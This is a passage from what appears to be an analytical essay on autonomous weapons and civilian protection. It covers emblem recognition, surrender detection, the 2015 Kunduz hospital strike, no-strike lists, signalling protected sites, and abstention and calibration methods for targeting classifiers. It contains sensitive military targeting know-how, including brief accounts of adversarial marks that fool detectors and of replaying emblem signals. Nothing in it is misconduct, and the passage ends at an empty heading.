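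Even in daylight, a program trained to recognise the treaty emblems (the red cross, red crescent and red crystal) would have found none, because World Central Kitchen's logo is not one of them. The treaties do not give aid agencies' logos this status. Aid workers are still protected as civilians, and Just Security notes that Additional Protocol I separately protects relief personnel. Both protections apply even if their car is unmarked.

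Developers could add the charity's logo to the training images. But if the operators could not see the logo in the dark, a program searching the same video would probably have missed it too, on all three cars and for the same reason. The attack would then belong in the fourth row of the table, and checking the video with a program would have helped very little.

A detector might have changed the outcome if the night camera, or another sensor on the drone, had been able to show the logo clearly. A firm veto would then have had an advantage over a reminder to a human, because people who already believed that gunmen were in the cars might have explained the logo away, as the crew over Uruzgan explained away the signs of children. It would have been more useful still if the people who ordered the attack had been told which cars belonged to the charity.

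A list of protective markings is harder to maintain if it includes aid agencies' logos as well as the three treaty emblems, which are stable and whose display is restricted by law. Agencies use a great many logos, and a local charity can adopt a new one at any time. Each logo added to the list is another pattern that the program could confuse with something else and another sign that fighters could copy. Developers could limit the list to agencies working in a particular war, provided that someone kept it up to date.

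Just Security also argues that a program trained mainly on battlefield images can mistake aid work for military activity. Aid workers travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles. They store food in guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and talk regularly to armed groups. Just Security infers that emblems and logos are missing from the training images or treated as background, but it does not report on any particular dataset. If this is right, training the program to recognise the markings would remove one cause of error, though it might still treat unmarked aid convoys as suspicious.

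### Surrender

A soldier who surrenders gains protection immediately, without wearing any marking. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Critics quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* object that autonomous weapons cannot recognise the subtle cues that distinguish active fighters from those giving up.

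Two Australian companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, have tried to detect the more obvious signs of surrender. Devitt and colleagues reproduce stills from the companies' trials, in which a detector labelled a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. They suggest that software could also track a person who holds a gun, drops it, and then stands with raised hands. This sequence would be stronger evidence of surrender than a single frame, because a person with raised arms might be calling to a friend.

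Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that recognising surrender reliably requires recognising what the person intends, not just their posture. He accepts that machines can recognise tanks and may come to recognise soldiers. But the gestures that indicate surrender differ between countries and between kinds of military unit, and the two sides may not share conventions. A weapon that recognises only a few standard poses will miss someone who surrenders in another way.

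According to Sparrow, surrender involves several intentions. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and to place themselves in the enemy's power. They also intend the enemy to see this, and they intend to make it so plain that failing to see it would be unreasonable. Surrender resembles a promise because both are made by expressing them properly. People are good at recognising such intentions in one another, but Sparrow expects this to be extremely hard for machines.

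A supporter of minimally-just AI could reply that the weapon can hold fire whenever it detects raised hands, without judging intent, even if this spares some people who are pretending. This works for sincere soldiers who use a gesture the program recognises. Sparrow objects that enemy soldiers would quickly learn to raise their hands whenever such a weapon appeared and resume fighting once it had left. Feigned surrender is perfidy, the betrayal of an enemy's trust in the law's protections. It is illegal, but may go undetected if the weapon keeps no pictures. A weapon designed to detect the pretence would have to determine whether a soldier who feigned surrender before is now sincere.

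Even a sincere surrender causes problems when no soldiers are nearby to take prisoners. Sparrow notes that people who surrendered to a lone machine might be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time, because nobody had captured them. Their enemies could then start to see every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he thinks would be disastrous.

Sparrow wrote in 2015 that reliable real-time recognition of objects by moving systems was beyond the best computer vision, but detectors have improved a great deal since. His argument about intention does not depend on that claim, because even a perfect detector of raised hands would detect only the gesture and not the intention to surrender.

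A separate dispute concerns how reliably a machine must recognise surrender. Sparrow describes three increasingly strict standards, which are how soldiers actually perform, how they would perform if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. In an invented example, ordinary troops miss 12 of 100 surrenders, conscientious troops miss five, and a machine misses eight. The machine would satisfy someone who only wants fewer deaths, but not someone who thinks a surrendering soldier is owed the same care whether the enemy sends a person or a robot. Sparrow did not choose between the standards, but he doubted that machines would soon meet even the lowest.

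He also considers limiting what such weapons may attack, for example to people who are firing and so have plainly not surrendered. Enemy troops would learn to stop firing when the weapon came near. This would be legitimate, since soldiers are allowed to cease fire in the hope of going unnoticed, but it would make the weapon much less useful to the force using it. Asking a human before every attack would remove the need for the machine to recognise surrender, but the weapon would be useless where communications fail.

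### Wounds

Soldiers too badly wounded to defend themselves are also protected, and they need not signal anything. An unconscious soldier has no intention to express, so his protection depends on what he is still able to do. Sparrow's account of surrender therefore does not apply directly to these cases.

Hinck and colleagues propose recognising wounded people by pose estimation, in which software locates a person's head, trunk and limbs and classifies the posture. They would train the software on ordinary and thermal images taken by day and by night. If it detected someone who seemed to be wounded or surrendering, it would alert the operator or call off the attack. They have not trained or tested the software.

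The main difficulty is that a soldier lying in ambush may look much like a wounded one. Each may lie still, half hidden, with a rifle beside him, but the wounded soldier is protected and the one in ambush is a lawful target. Intention matters here only for telling the two apart. Watching for longer may help, because a soldier in ambush will eventually shift position or raise his weapon. But a wounded soldier may also crawl towards cover, and one in ambush may not move for hours.

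Hinck and colleagues want to collect training images from drone videos on the internet, and they reproduce stills of soldiers lying wounded or dead, some from just before a drone dropped its payload. Annotators would have to decide from the video alone who was wounded and who was hiding, and would often have to guess. Armed forces also choose which videos to publish, so the collection would leave out many cases in which a crew was unsure and held back.

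At one point Hinck and colleagues extend the idea of a protective sign to every situation except active fighting. They acknowledge that the task then becomes recognising combatants and excluding everyone else. The program can no longer rely on a short list of signs and must determine from the air who is taking part in hostilities.

### Misuse and deception

If weapons automatically turned away from red crosses, fighters would have a stronger reason to misuse the emblem. Galliott and Scholz reply that misuse can expose them. Emblems are designed to be conspicuous, so surveillance could pick out new ones, and officers could ask the Red Cross whether each is genuine. If planners found that one was false, they could order a strike that the weapon would not block. The weapon would also record each refusal to strike for people to review afterwards.

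Devitt and colleagues add that a recogniser need not rely on the emblem alone. If the rest of the image looks like a tank, the evidence conflicts and the program can refer the case to people. This method works well for a tank but much less well for an ambulance that carries fighters, because everything visible to the camera is what one would expect of a real ambulance.

Hinck and colleagues are less optimistic, at least about emblems that only machines can read. An observer can photograph a cross painted on an arms store, and public criticism may follow. But if a drone with poor communications avoids a target because of a signal that no person can see, even the drone's own side may never learn of it. People cannot punish misuse they do not know about, and armed forces may lose trust in the emblem. This is less of a problem for visible emblems, as long as the weapon records what its sensors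 detected.

An enemy could also try to deceive the recogniser itself, making a military vehicle register as protected or a hospital's emblem unreadable. Small changes to an object's surface can make a neural network mislabel it, even when people notice nothing odd. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which marks resembling wear led a program to read every altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. They prefer a later study, which found that the same signs did not fool programs that first have to locate the sign in a whole scene. They think the earlier researchers made the attack too easy by cropping the pictures by hand.

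This reply shows that some reported attacks were less practical than they seemed, but not that a detector is safe, because different marks might fool it. Galliott and Scholz accept that the question needs more research. They want developers to share their code and training images openly, so that outsiders can find the weaknesses and poorer countries can afford the technology, but enemies could study the same material. Devitt and colleagues would require training data to be protected against tampering, and would forbid developers to build on networks trained with unverified data.

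Hiding an emblem from a minimally-just weapon leaves the people it protects no worse off than they would be with an ordinary weapon, as long as nobody treats the machine's failure to detect an emblem as evidence that none is there. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a building is a marked clinic. If a machine that detects 80% of emblems finds none, the chance falls to about 0.4%. If darkness or deception has prevented the machine from detecting emblems at all, the chance is still 2%, but an officer who does not know this may feel just as reassured.

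Galliott and Scholz also consider an enemy who damages the weapon's sensor in self-defence. They argue that the detector is then no longer needed, because humanitarian objects do not shoot at weapons. But the shots may come from a gun next to a clinic, and the clinic would still be protected.

### Athena AI

Athena AI, a company from Queensland, Australia, already sells software for this kind of work. Its decision-support tool for targeting analyses images from ordinary and infrared cameras. In its profile, the company claims that the tool speeds up the process from sensor to weapon, reduces the mental load on operators and improves compliance with the law of war. It lists several parts of the Australian armed forces as customers. Its partners include Skyborne Technologies, which took part in the trials on surrender.

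The profile gives no figures for any of these benefits. Under quality accreditations, it lists independent reviews by an institute at Deakin University and by human-factors specialists at the Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian government's defence research agency, but without their results. The agency's weapons division is also one of the company's customers. A buyer would want to know how independent the agency's reviewers were of that division, though the connection does not discredit their review.

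To assess the claim about compliance with the law of war, a buyer would need to know how many emblems and surrenders the software misses at different distances and angles, by day and in infrared, and how often it reports one that isn't there. Measuring its effect on operators requires separate experiments. Faster targeting could even work against compliance if operators used the time saved to approve more strikes instead of examining each target for longer.

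## Registered locations and transmitted identification signals

A painted emblem may not be visible in darkness, through dust or on an infrared camera. An armed force can still avoid a protected site, such as a hospital, that it cannot recognise from the air if someone has given it the site's coordinates or if the site transmits an identifying signal.

### No-strike lists

To get a hospital on to a no-strike list, its staff or an aid agency send its coordinates to the armed forces, directly or through an intermediary such as a United Nations office. Headquarters staff then add the hospital to the list, and planners check proposed targets against it. If a strike has not gone through this planning, the list has to reach the crew or the weapon another way, for example as marks on a digital map.

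Each step can introduce an error. If the second decimal place of a latitude is off by one, the hospital's recorded position shifts by more than a kilometre. A correct entry can also become outdated when a clinic moves into a tent or a school opens in a former barracks. A school in Minab, Iran, had an outdated entry of this kind. If a hospital closes and fighters move in, the old entry wrongly lists the building as protected.

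Devitt and colleagues report that information about civilian sites is often inaccurate or incomplete, while targeting staff focus on intelligence about the enemy. They describe a system that USAID, the American aid agency, was developing in 2023. Aid organisations would update their own entries in a standard format, and military computers would import them over existing data links. The US government dismantled USAID in 2025, so the system would need another sponsor.

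A list of protected places helps only if the attacker wants to avoid them. Devitt and colleagues cite evidence from The New York Times that Russia and Syria intentionally attacked protected medical facilities. Such an attacker could use a list of hospitals to choose targets.

### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

An American AC-130U gunship, a large aircraft that circles its target while firing, destroyed the main building of a trauma hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran the hospital. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) lists 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016) counted 42 dead, 14 of them its own staff.

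The U.S. military had been correctly notified of the hospital's location before the strike. The hospital had been in the no-strike database of U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) since October 2014, and as fighting spread through Kunduz, MSF also sent the coordinates of its four sites in the city to several American and Afghan headquarters. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that both the hospital's coordinates and its database entry were correct.

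The gunship took off 69 minutes early to support American special forces, so its crew had no briefing and no up-to-date mission material. On the way, one of its main communications systems failed. Over Kunduz, the crew took defensive measures against a threat from the ground, which made it harder to locate targets precisely.

Afghan troops were planning to raid a government compound that, according to CENTCOM, insurgents controlled. The American ground commander was 500 metres away and could not see it. His controller, the soldier who directs aircraft, gave the crew the compound's coordinates, but the aircraft's sensors pointed to a field. The crew searched nearby, found a large compound 300 metres away and asked whether this was the target. The commander checked with the Afghans, and 15 seconds later the controller said yes, mistakenly confirming the hospital as the target.

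The crew then reported nine men walking around. The controller replied that the Taliban held the compound, so the nine were hostile. When the aircraft moved directly over the city, its sensors became more accurate. A crew member entered the coordinates again and saw a different compound, the real target, about 400 metres from the hospital.

This could have ended the mistake, but the crew asked for a description instead. The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side, which roughly matched the hospital. A sensor operator complained that the controller was "being very vague". The crew, which had seen no hostile act, asked whether the target was the T-shaped building. The controller had never seen the target but said it was.

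The gunship opened fire at 2:08 am, after the crew had watched the hospital for 68 minutes. From 2:19, MSF staff were telling American officials that the hospital was under attack. The gunship stopped at 2:38, after firing 211 rounds. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) reports that General Joseph Votel, who then led CENTCOM, said investigators had found no gunfire coming from the hospital.

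U.S. Forces-Afghanistan faulted the crew for not checking the position against a no-strike list. CENTCOM adds that the crew had no ready access to the list during the strike. If so, an order to consult it would have achieved little. CENTCOM also found that the hospital had no recognised emblem readily visible to the crew at night. Devitt and colleagues, however, state that the hospitals attacked in Kunduz and Yemen displayed a red crescent. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the Kunduz crew could not see the emblem in the dark.

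### What an automatic check would have caught

Suppose the gunship's computer had compared the place the crew was aiming at with a copy of the list stored on board.

| What went wrong | Would the check have caught it? |
|---|---|
| The crew left without a briefing or current mission material | No, but an up-to-date list on board would have made this less dangerous |
| A communications system failed | No, but a stored list would still have worked |
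| The coordinates led the crew to a field | No, because the field was not a listed site |
| The crew chose the hospital as the likely target | Yes |
| The controller called nine unseen people hostile | No |
| The crew trusted a vague description over the coordinates | Yes, because it was again aiming at the hospital |
| Headquarters learned the true aiming point only seconds before the attack | Yes, because the alarm would have come earlier, on the aircraft |
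| Commanders took almost 20 minutes to connect MSF's calls with the gunship | No, unless headquarters could also see the alarm |

The check has to use the actual aiming point. If the computer had compared only the controller's coordinates with the list, it would have checked the intended target and given no warning about the hospital.

The computer also needs a margin for error when it checks a target against the listed sites. The distances in the investigation report on the Kunduz strike suggest that the aircraft's sensors were initially off by 100 to 300 metres. To guarantee an alarm despite an error that large, the computer would have to treat everything within 300 metres of a listed site as suspect, an area of about 28 hectares. In a city, many lawful targets would fall inside such circles, and crews might learn to ignore the alarm. A margin of more than 400 metres would also have flagged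 the intended target in Kunduz. A much smaller margin would have been enough once the aircraft was overhead and its sensors were more accurate, so the computer should repeat the check just before firing.

An alarm that named the hospital would have been harder to dismiss than a field in the wrong place. But a crew convinced that the Taliban had captured the building might still have continued, unless the system required approval from someone outside the aircraft.

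The commander of U.S. Forces-Afghanistan approved recommendations that include backup plans for failed communications and a written procedure for using the no-strike list. Both depend on people remembering them under pressure. In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) examined the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and argue that some errors are predictable because the system learns too little from them. If they are right, a check built into the aircraft is a better remedy than punishing one crew, though it would not have protected the family home in Kabul, which was not on the list.

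### Signals in Annex I

Additional Protocol I already allows medical units and transports to identify themselves by signals. Its Annex I gives medical aircraft a flashing blue light that no other aircraft may use. Medical transports can announce themselves by radio with an international urgency call followed by a signal that they are medical. A medical aircraft can also carry a transponder, a device that replies to a radar signal with an identifying code.

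These signals are optional additions to the emblem. They suit aircraft and ships, which already carry radios and often announce their routes in advance, but a village clinic is unlikely to have a transponder. They also depend on a pilot or radar operator noticing the signal and knowing what it means. A missile that identifies targets only by building shape will not respond to a blue light.

### An emblem for several kinds of sensor

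Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, develop their earlier idea of a "cross-frequency" emblem, one that different sensors can detect. In its active form, the protected place transmits. For a fixed hospital, the exchange has these steps:

1. The hospital continuously sends out a radar signal containing its position and a secure code.
2. An approaching weapon receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out where it is relative to the hospital.
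3. The weapon asks a database whether a protected site is registered there and whether the code is genuine.
4. It sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital.
5. If the tag replies, the weapon abandons the attack and steers out of the protected area.

Hinck and colleagues say that radar could give up to 30 seconds' warning before a missile arrives, perhaps enough to abort the attack or start evacuating. A missile flying at 250 metres a second is 7.5 kilometres away 30 seconds before impact. But the tag may have a much shorter range. If it can reply only within 500 metres, the missile has two seconds to receive the reply and turn.

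Requiring several confirmations makes the emblem harder to fake but easier to miss. In an invented example, the radar signal, the database and the tag each work 90% of the time, independently. If the weapon turns away only when all three work, it spares a real hospital 73% of the time. If any one is enough, it spares the hospital 99.9% of the time, but an enemy has to fake only one. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a human could decide unclear cases, but concede that the delay might give the defenders time to destroy the weapon.

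The passive form needs no transmitter, because the weapon itself recognises an emblem or a person's condition. Some cruise missiles navigate by measuring the ground with radar and comparing it with a stored map. One new suggestion is that medics arrange a field hospital's tents or containers in a cross of fixed dimensions, which such a missile could recognise in the dark. This would work only for large hospitals and for missiles with that kind of guidance, and fighters could copy the layout.

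### Proving that a signal is genuine

To deter misuse of signals that people cannot see, Hinck and colleagues want each emblem to carry a digital certificate, like the ones web browsers use to check that a bank's website is genuine. They propose that the ICRC act as the trusted authority and sign a statement that the emblem belongs to a particular hospital. The weapon would check the signature. If fighters took over the hospital, the authority could publish a signed notice revoking the certificate.

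The usual kind of certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, while a simple electronic tag holds about one, so engineers would have to shorten the certificate, which seems manageable. A harder problem is that an enemy could record a hospital's signal and replay it from an arms depot. Including the hospital's position in the signed statement would expose the copy if the weapon could locate the signal's source. The weapon could also send a random number for the transmitter to sign with a secret key, and a recording could not produce that signature. Neither method would help if fighters stole the transmitter and used it near the registered position.

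Revocations also have to reach the weapon, because a missile with no radio link will still accept a certificate that was revoked after its list of valid certificates was last updated. Hinck and colleagues mention the possibility of revoking every emblem used by an offending side. That would deter misuse, but it would also remove the signal from that side's real hospitals, making them harder for a machine to recognise even though their patients would still be legally protected.

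### Whiteflag

Whiteflag is a free, open standard for messages between armed forces, aid organisations and civilians. A hospital could use it to announce its protected status, an emergency or a change in its situation. The sender writes the message to a blockchain, a shared record copied across many computers, which makes entries hard to alter or delete. Recipients can verify who sent it. The sender can encrypt the message so that only chosen parties can read it, and can conceal its own identity from everyone else.

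Devitt and colleagues, who include one of Whiteflag's developers, argue that no user would control such a network and that armies could not deny having received a warning. The copies could update themselves when communications returned after a breakdown. They would combine Whiteflag messages with satellite images, reports from residents and other sources, giving more weight to reports that agree across different kinds of source. They also suggest that soldiers could use Whiteflag to announce their surrender.

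Hinck and colleagues considered a blockchain for their emblem and rejected it. They think it would be complex to run and that a small group usually ends up governing such systems anyway. The opposing sides would still have to agree on who may issue and revoke emblems, and a neutral organisation already oversees the traditional emblem. Their argument is convincing for revocation, because someone has to decide whether a clinic has become a command post. Whiteflag's permanent record would be more useful after an attack, when investigators want to know who received which warning and when.

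In Kunduz, though, the armed forces did not deny having the hospital's position, but the gunship's crew lacked it. Whiteflag would have helped only if the gunship had been able to receive and use its messages. Devitt and colleagues rate Whiteflag at level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness. It works technically, but developers still have to test it in operations and connect it safely to military systems.

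### The ICRC's digital emblem

The ICRC's digital emblem is meant to protect hospitals and aid organisations from cyberattacks, but it would not protect their buildings from missiles. A hospital would attach a machine-readable mark to its servers, network addresses or data, and an attacker's software could look for the mark and leave those systems alone.

The ICRC set out the idea of a digital emblem in a 2022 report. In 2024 an international conference of states and Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations encouraged the ICRC to continue this work, and in 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, formed a working group on digital emblems. Until there is a common standard, attackers cannot reliably check for the emblem. The emblem would also show criminals which computers belong to hospitals.

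### Who transmits and who listens

A transmitter reveals its bearer's location. This matters little for a large hospital whose location is well known, but a medic travelling with soldiers could reveal the whole unit's position. Hinck and colleagues therefore recommend short-range tags or visible emblems for mobile units. Whiteflag's encryption can restrict who reads a message, but the hospital must still trust every army that receives it. Hinck and colleagues also warn that tracking people to protect them could put soldiers and civilians under constant surveillance.

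Jamming could make a hospital seem unmarked. Armies that jam radio and satellite navigation to stop drones may also block the emblem's signal unintentionally. Using several frequencies and storing a copy of the no-strike list on the weapon would reduce the risk. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge the danger but ultimately rely on the warring sides to respect the new emblem as they should respect the old one.

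Weapons must also be able to receive the signal. Hinck and colleagues call for an international agreement under which manufacturers would equip new weapons and armies would refit or retire old ones, though they doubt that every government would enforce it. Small drones also often drop grenades that have no sensors. A partial agreement would still help, since each weapon that can receive the signal is one less danger to a hospital with a transmitter. A signal from the World Central Kitchen cars in Gaza could have reached a drone whose operators could not see the logo at night.

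But wider use of beacons could leave ambulances without them worse off. Devitt and colleagues suggest that the absence of an official beacon can help expose a military vehicle disguised with a red cross. Suppose a district has 100 real ambulances and 10 false ones, none of the false ones with a beacon. If 40 of the real ambulances have beacons, 60 of the 70 vehicles without them are real, or 86%. If 95 have beacons, only 5 of the 15 vehicles without them are real, or 33%. The crews of those five ambulances, probably from the poorest clinics, would face more suspicion.

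Farmers and shepherds are unlikely to have a beacon or an entry on any list. Hinck and colleagues suggested in 2023 that armies could reverse the system by putting electronic tags on all handheld weapons and treating anyone without a tag as protected. This would spare a farmer carrying a shovel, but every manufacturer would have to tag new weapons and every armed force would have to tag its old ones. In a counterinsurgency, fighters could buy untagged rifles or remove the tags. The system would also classify a villager who kept a tagged rifle to guard his animals as a fighter.

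## Measuring doubt and declining to classify

A farmer with a shovel has no protective emblem or beacon for a drone to detect. A machine could still avoid labelling him a fighter by giving no label when its evidence is too weak, which engineers call abstention. To abstain in the right cases, the machine needs a measure of doubt that is high when its label is likely to be wrong. A low confidence score is only a rough guide to which labels are wrong.

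### Why a case can be doubtful

In an invented example, a program gives three men the same 60% score for "fighter", each for a different reason.

One man carries something that appears in the image as a streak nine pixels long and could be a rifle or a shovel. The evidence is noisy, so a closer camera would help but more training images would not.

Another man stands in full view, wearing a crop sprayer's tank on his back and holding its metal wand. The image is sharp, but the sprayer is unfamiliar to the program because its training data contained none. Watching him for longer with the same program may not help, but anyone from the district could identify the sprayer at once.

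The last man is assembling a bomb in his workshop. Nobody doubts what he is doing, but lawyers disagree about whether it makes him a lawful target. No sensor can settle that disagreement, because it is about what the category means. Someone with legal authority has to decide what it covers, preferably before annotators start labelling.

This doubt about the category can disappear during training. If six annotators call such men fighters and four call them civilians, and the developers store only the majority label, the network learns that they are all fighters and may give the next one a 99% probability of being a fighter. If the developers keep the 6–4 split, the network can learn to give 60%, but an operator cannot tell this from a 60% caused by a blurred image.

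A probability also doesn't show how much information it is based on. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat this "background knowledge" as a separate part of any risk assessment. It includes how relevant the data are and whether experts agree. A 60% score from one frame deserves less trust than one from an hour of video, so a useful warning would give the reason for the doubt as well as the number.

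### Chow's rule

The classical rule for abstention comes from C. K. Chow. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites his 1957 paper on character recognition and his 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. A machine that reads characters can leave a smudged one for a clerk, which takes a little time but may prevent a mistake. The general form of the rule, given in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), is to reject a case when the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from rejecting.

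For a strike, let p be the probability that the target is lawful, F the loss from a false positive, M the loss from a miss and d the loss from asking a human.

| Choice | Expected cost | If F = 100, M = 10 and d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | (1 − p)F | 100(1 − p) |
| Hold fire | pM | 10p |
| Ask | d | 2 |

The machine chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. The expected loss is 10p for holding fire, 100(1 − p) for striking and 2 for deferring to a human. The machine therefore holds fire when p is below 0.2, strikes when p is above 0.98 and defers between these values. At p = 0.5, for instance, the expected loss is 5 for holding fire, 50 for striking and 2 for deferring.

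If the machine could not ask a human, it would strike whenever p was above about 0.91, the same threshold as in the earlier formula for balancing the value of a strike against the harm of a mistake. The option of asking therefore raises the threshold for striking.

The difference is larger for valuable targets. If the penalty for a miss (M) rises from 10 to 400, a machine that cannot defer to a human will strike anyone who is more than 20% likely to be a lawful target. A machine that can defer will still strike only above 98%, because that threshold, 1 − d/F, does not depend on M. A valuable target justifies deferring more often, but it does not justify striking on weaker evidence as long as a human can answer in time.

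Urgency weakens this safeguard. If d rises to 8 because the target may escape during the delay, while F and M keep their original values, the machine asks a human only when its confidence is between 80% and 92%. If d exceeds about 9.1, it never asks.

Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were completely known. It cites later work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were badly wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the probabilities "impossible in practice". If the true probability is 70% but the program calculates 99%, it strikes at an expected cost of 30, compared with 2 for asking a human.

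However, the program only needs to determine which side of the cut-off a case falls on, not its exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the cut-off is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. This is harder to determine when the cut-off is 98%, because an error of a few percentage points can lead to a strike in a case that should have been referred to a human.

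A weapon could also abstain without calculating probabilities. Musandu (2014) proposed a weapon that matches each target against a set of rules. If its data trigger two rules at once, the weapon cancels the resulting actions and waits for new data. If an attack is merely "not forbidden", the weapon gives a human operator the option to carry it out. This untested design would catch contradictions between rules, but it would miss a wrong label that triggered only one rule.

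### Costs the law limits

Chow's rule works with whatever penalties the user enters. An army could set the penalty for a false positive (F) at 1 and the penalty for a miss (M) at 1,000. A machine that couldn't refer doubtful cases to a human would then strike people who were 99% likely to be civilians. The calculation would be correct, but the attack would violate the presumption of civilian status.

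The law limits each of the three numbers. An attacker cannot reduce F on the grounds that the civilians live on the enemy's side or that an investigation is unlikely. M can reflect the danger to the attacker's troops, but the "fairly confident" standard that Schmitt, Hathaway and Lederman proposed would stop a large M from justifying a strike on weak evidence. A designer could implement that standard by requiring p to exceed both Chow's threshold and a fixed minimum.

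The duty to take feasible precautions to verify a target limits how high d, the burden of asking, can be set. If a drone has fuel for another hour and an analyst is free, a commander cannot skip the check just because it is inconvenient. An army could also raise d by assigning one analyst to supervise 50 drones. The formula would then lead to fewer questions, even though the army could have made them feasible by hiring more analysts.

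People also disagree about who should set these costs. Blanchard and colleagues argue that a forum with many kinds of participants should decide, through deliberation, how much risk from autonomous weapons is acceptable. They admit that the community such a forum would represent is hard to define, since it would have to be global. Civilians in the war zone are the most exposed to F, but they usually have no say in an army's software settings.

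### Calibration

Chow's rule can use a program's scores as probabilities only if they are well calibrated, which means that about 70% of the vehicles scored at 70% really are hostile. Developers usually check and correct this as follows:

1. They set aside labelled images that they did not use in training.
2. They run the program on these images and group the results by score, for example from 60% to 70%.
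3. In each group, they compare the average score with the share of labels that were right.
4. They fit a correction that closes the gap and test it on further images.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides all the raw scores by the same number before the softmax formula turns them into shares. The truck that scored 66% for "pickup with mounted gun", 24% for "ordinary pickup" and 10% for "background" had raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Dividing these by 2 changes the shares to about 50%, 30% and 19%. The truck keeps its label because the scores stay in the same order, but the lower confidence may now lead the machine to refer the decision to a human.

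A classifier that is well calibrated in a test may not stay so in the field. If half the test vehicles were hostile, a calibrated score of 99.5% means odds of 199 to 1 that the vehicle is hostile. On a road where only one vehicle in 100 is hostile, the same evidence gives odds of about 2 to 1, or 67%. Developers can correct for this if the vehicles otherwise look the same as they did in the test and the new base rate is known, which it seldom is in a counterinsurgency.

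Calibration is also an average over a group of cases, so a program that is well calibrated overall can still endanger the drivers of one type of vehicle. If a program scores 1,000 vehicles at 95%, it is well calibrated when 950 of the labels are right. But if 80 of those vehicles are water tankers and the program is wrong about 40 of them, it is right about tankers only half the time and about everything else nearly 99% of the time.

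Testing a high threshold takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the error rate above the threshold is no more than 2%, testers need about 150 independent cases above it with no errors. They need this many for each group whose error rate they want to establish separately, such as tankers or farm trailers.

### Selective classification

In selective classification, a program classifies only the cases in which it is most confident. Coverage is the share of cases it classifies, and risk is the error rate among them. To draw a risk-coverage curve, testers rank the test images by confidence and count the errors in the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) discusses the similar accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accuracy changes as the program rejects more cases. Such curves are useful when nobody can agree on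 how to weigh errors against rejections, because a commander can see how well the program performs at each rejection rate. They can be laborious to draw, since some programs need retraining for each new rejection rate.

The invented figures below are for two programs, each with 150 errors in 1,000 images.

| Coverage | Program A: errors | Program A: risk | Program B: errors | Program B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
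| 100% | 150 | 15% | 150 | 15% |
| 80% | 60 | 7.5% | 90 | 11% |
| 50% | 10 | 2% | 60 | 12% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.5% | 50 | 25% |

Abstention works well for program A, because most of its errors have low scores. Program B has 50 errors among its 200 most confident answers, so a commander who accepts only those answers gets a higher error rate than one who accepts everything. The two programs have the same overall accuracy, so a test that reported only that figure would not reveal this difference.

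The curve can also mislead if it combines both kinds of error. Where 99% of vehicles are civilian, a program can get a very low risk by answering the easy civilian cases and still be wrong about most of the few vehicles it calls hostile. Testers therefore need a separate curve for the label "lawful target". *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method that distinguishes the two kinds of error and limits the rejection rate separately for each class. Such a limit would prevent a program from keeping its errors down by passing nearly every civilian to a human.

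### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that has a known chance of including the right one. Developers can add it to an existing recogniser without retraining it. For a guarantee of 90%, they could proceed as follows:

1. They take 99 labelled images that the network has not seen.
2. For each image, they subtract the share that the network gave to the correct class from 100%. A high result means that the correct label looked unlikely to the network.
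3. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 80%.
4. For a new image, they keep every label whose share is at least 20%, since 100% minus 20% equals the cut-off.

For the truck with shares of 66%, 24% and 10%, the set contains two labels, "pickup with mounted gun" and "ordinary pickup". The machine gives an answer only when one label remains, so it abstains.

The set is guaranteed to include the right label at least 90% of the time, however bad the recogniser is, but a bad recogniser produces larger sets. It is easy to read too much into this guarantee.

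The 90% guarantee applies to all cases together, so more than 10% of the machine's single-label answers may be wrong. In 1,000 cases, up to about 100 sets may leave out the right label. If 400 sets contain a single label and all 100 mistakes are among them, a quarter of the single-label answers are wrong even though the guarantee still holds.

Developers can instead calibrate on civilian vehicles alone, so that the sets leave out "civilian" for at most 10% of them. This limits the false-alarm rate, which is closer to what an officer wants. But on a road with 990 civilian vehicles and 10 hostile ones, a 10% limit still allows 99 false alarms. Reducing the limit to 0.1% requires calibrating on at least 999 correctly labelled civilian vehicles.

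The mathematics also assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, as if someone had shuffled them all together and drawn one at random. War tends to break this assumption. Armies change sensors and move to new provinces, and harvest brings more trailers onto the roads. Fighters who notice that drones attack pickups switch to ordinary cars. The calibration images may also be unrepresentative to begin with, because developers can include only cases whose correct classification someone could establish. Statisticians can reweight the old cases if they know how the mix has changed, but those cases may not include a fighter's new disguise.

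### Detecting unfamiliar images

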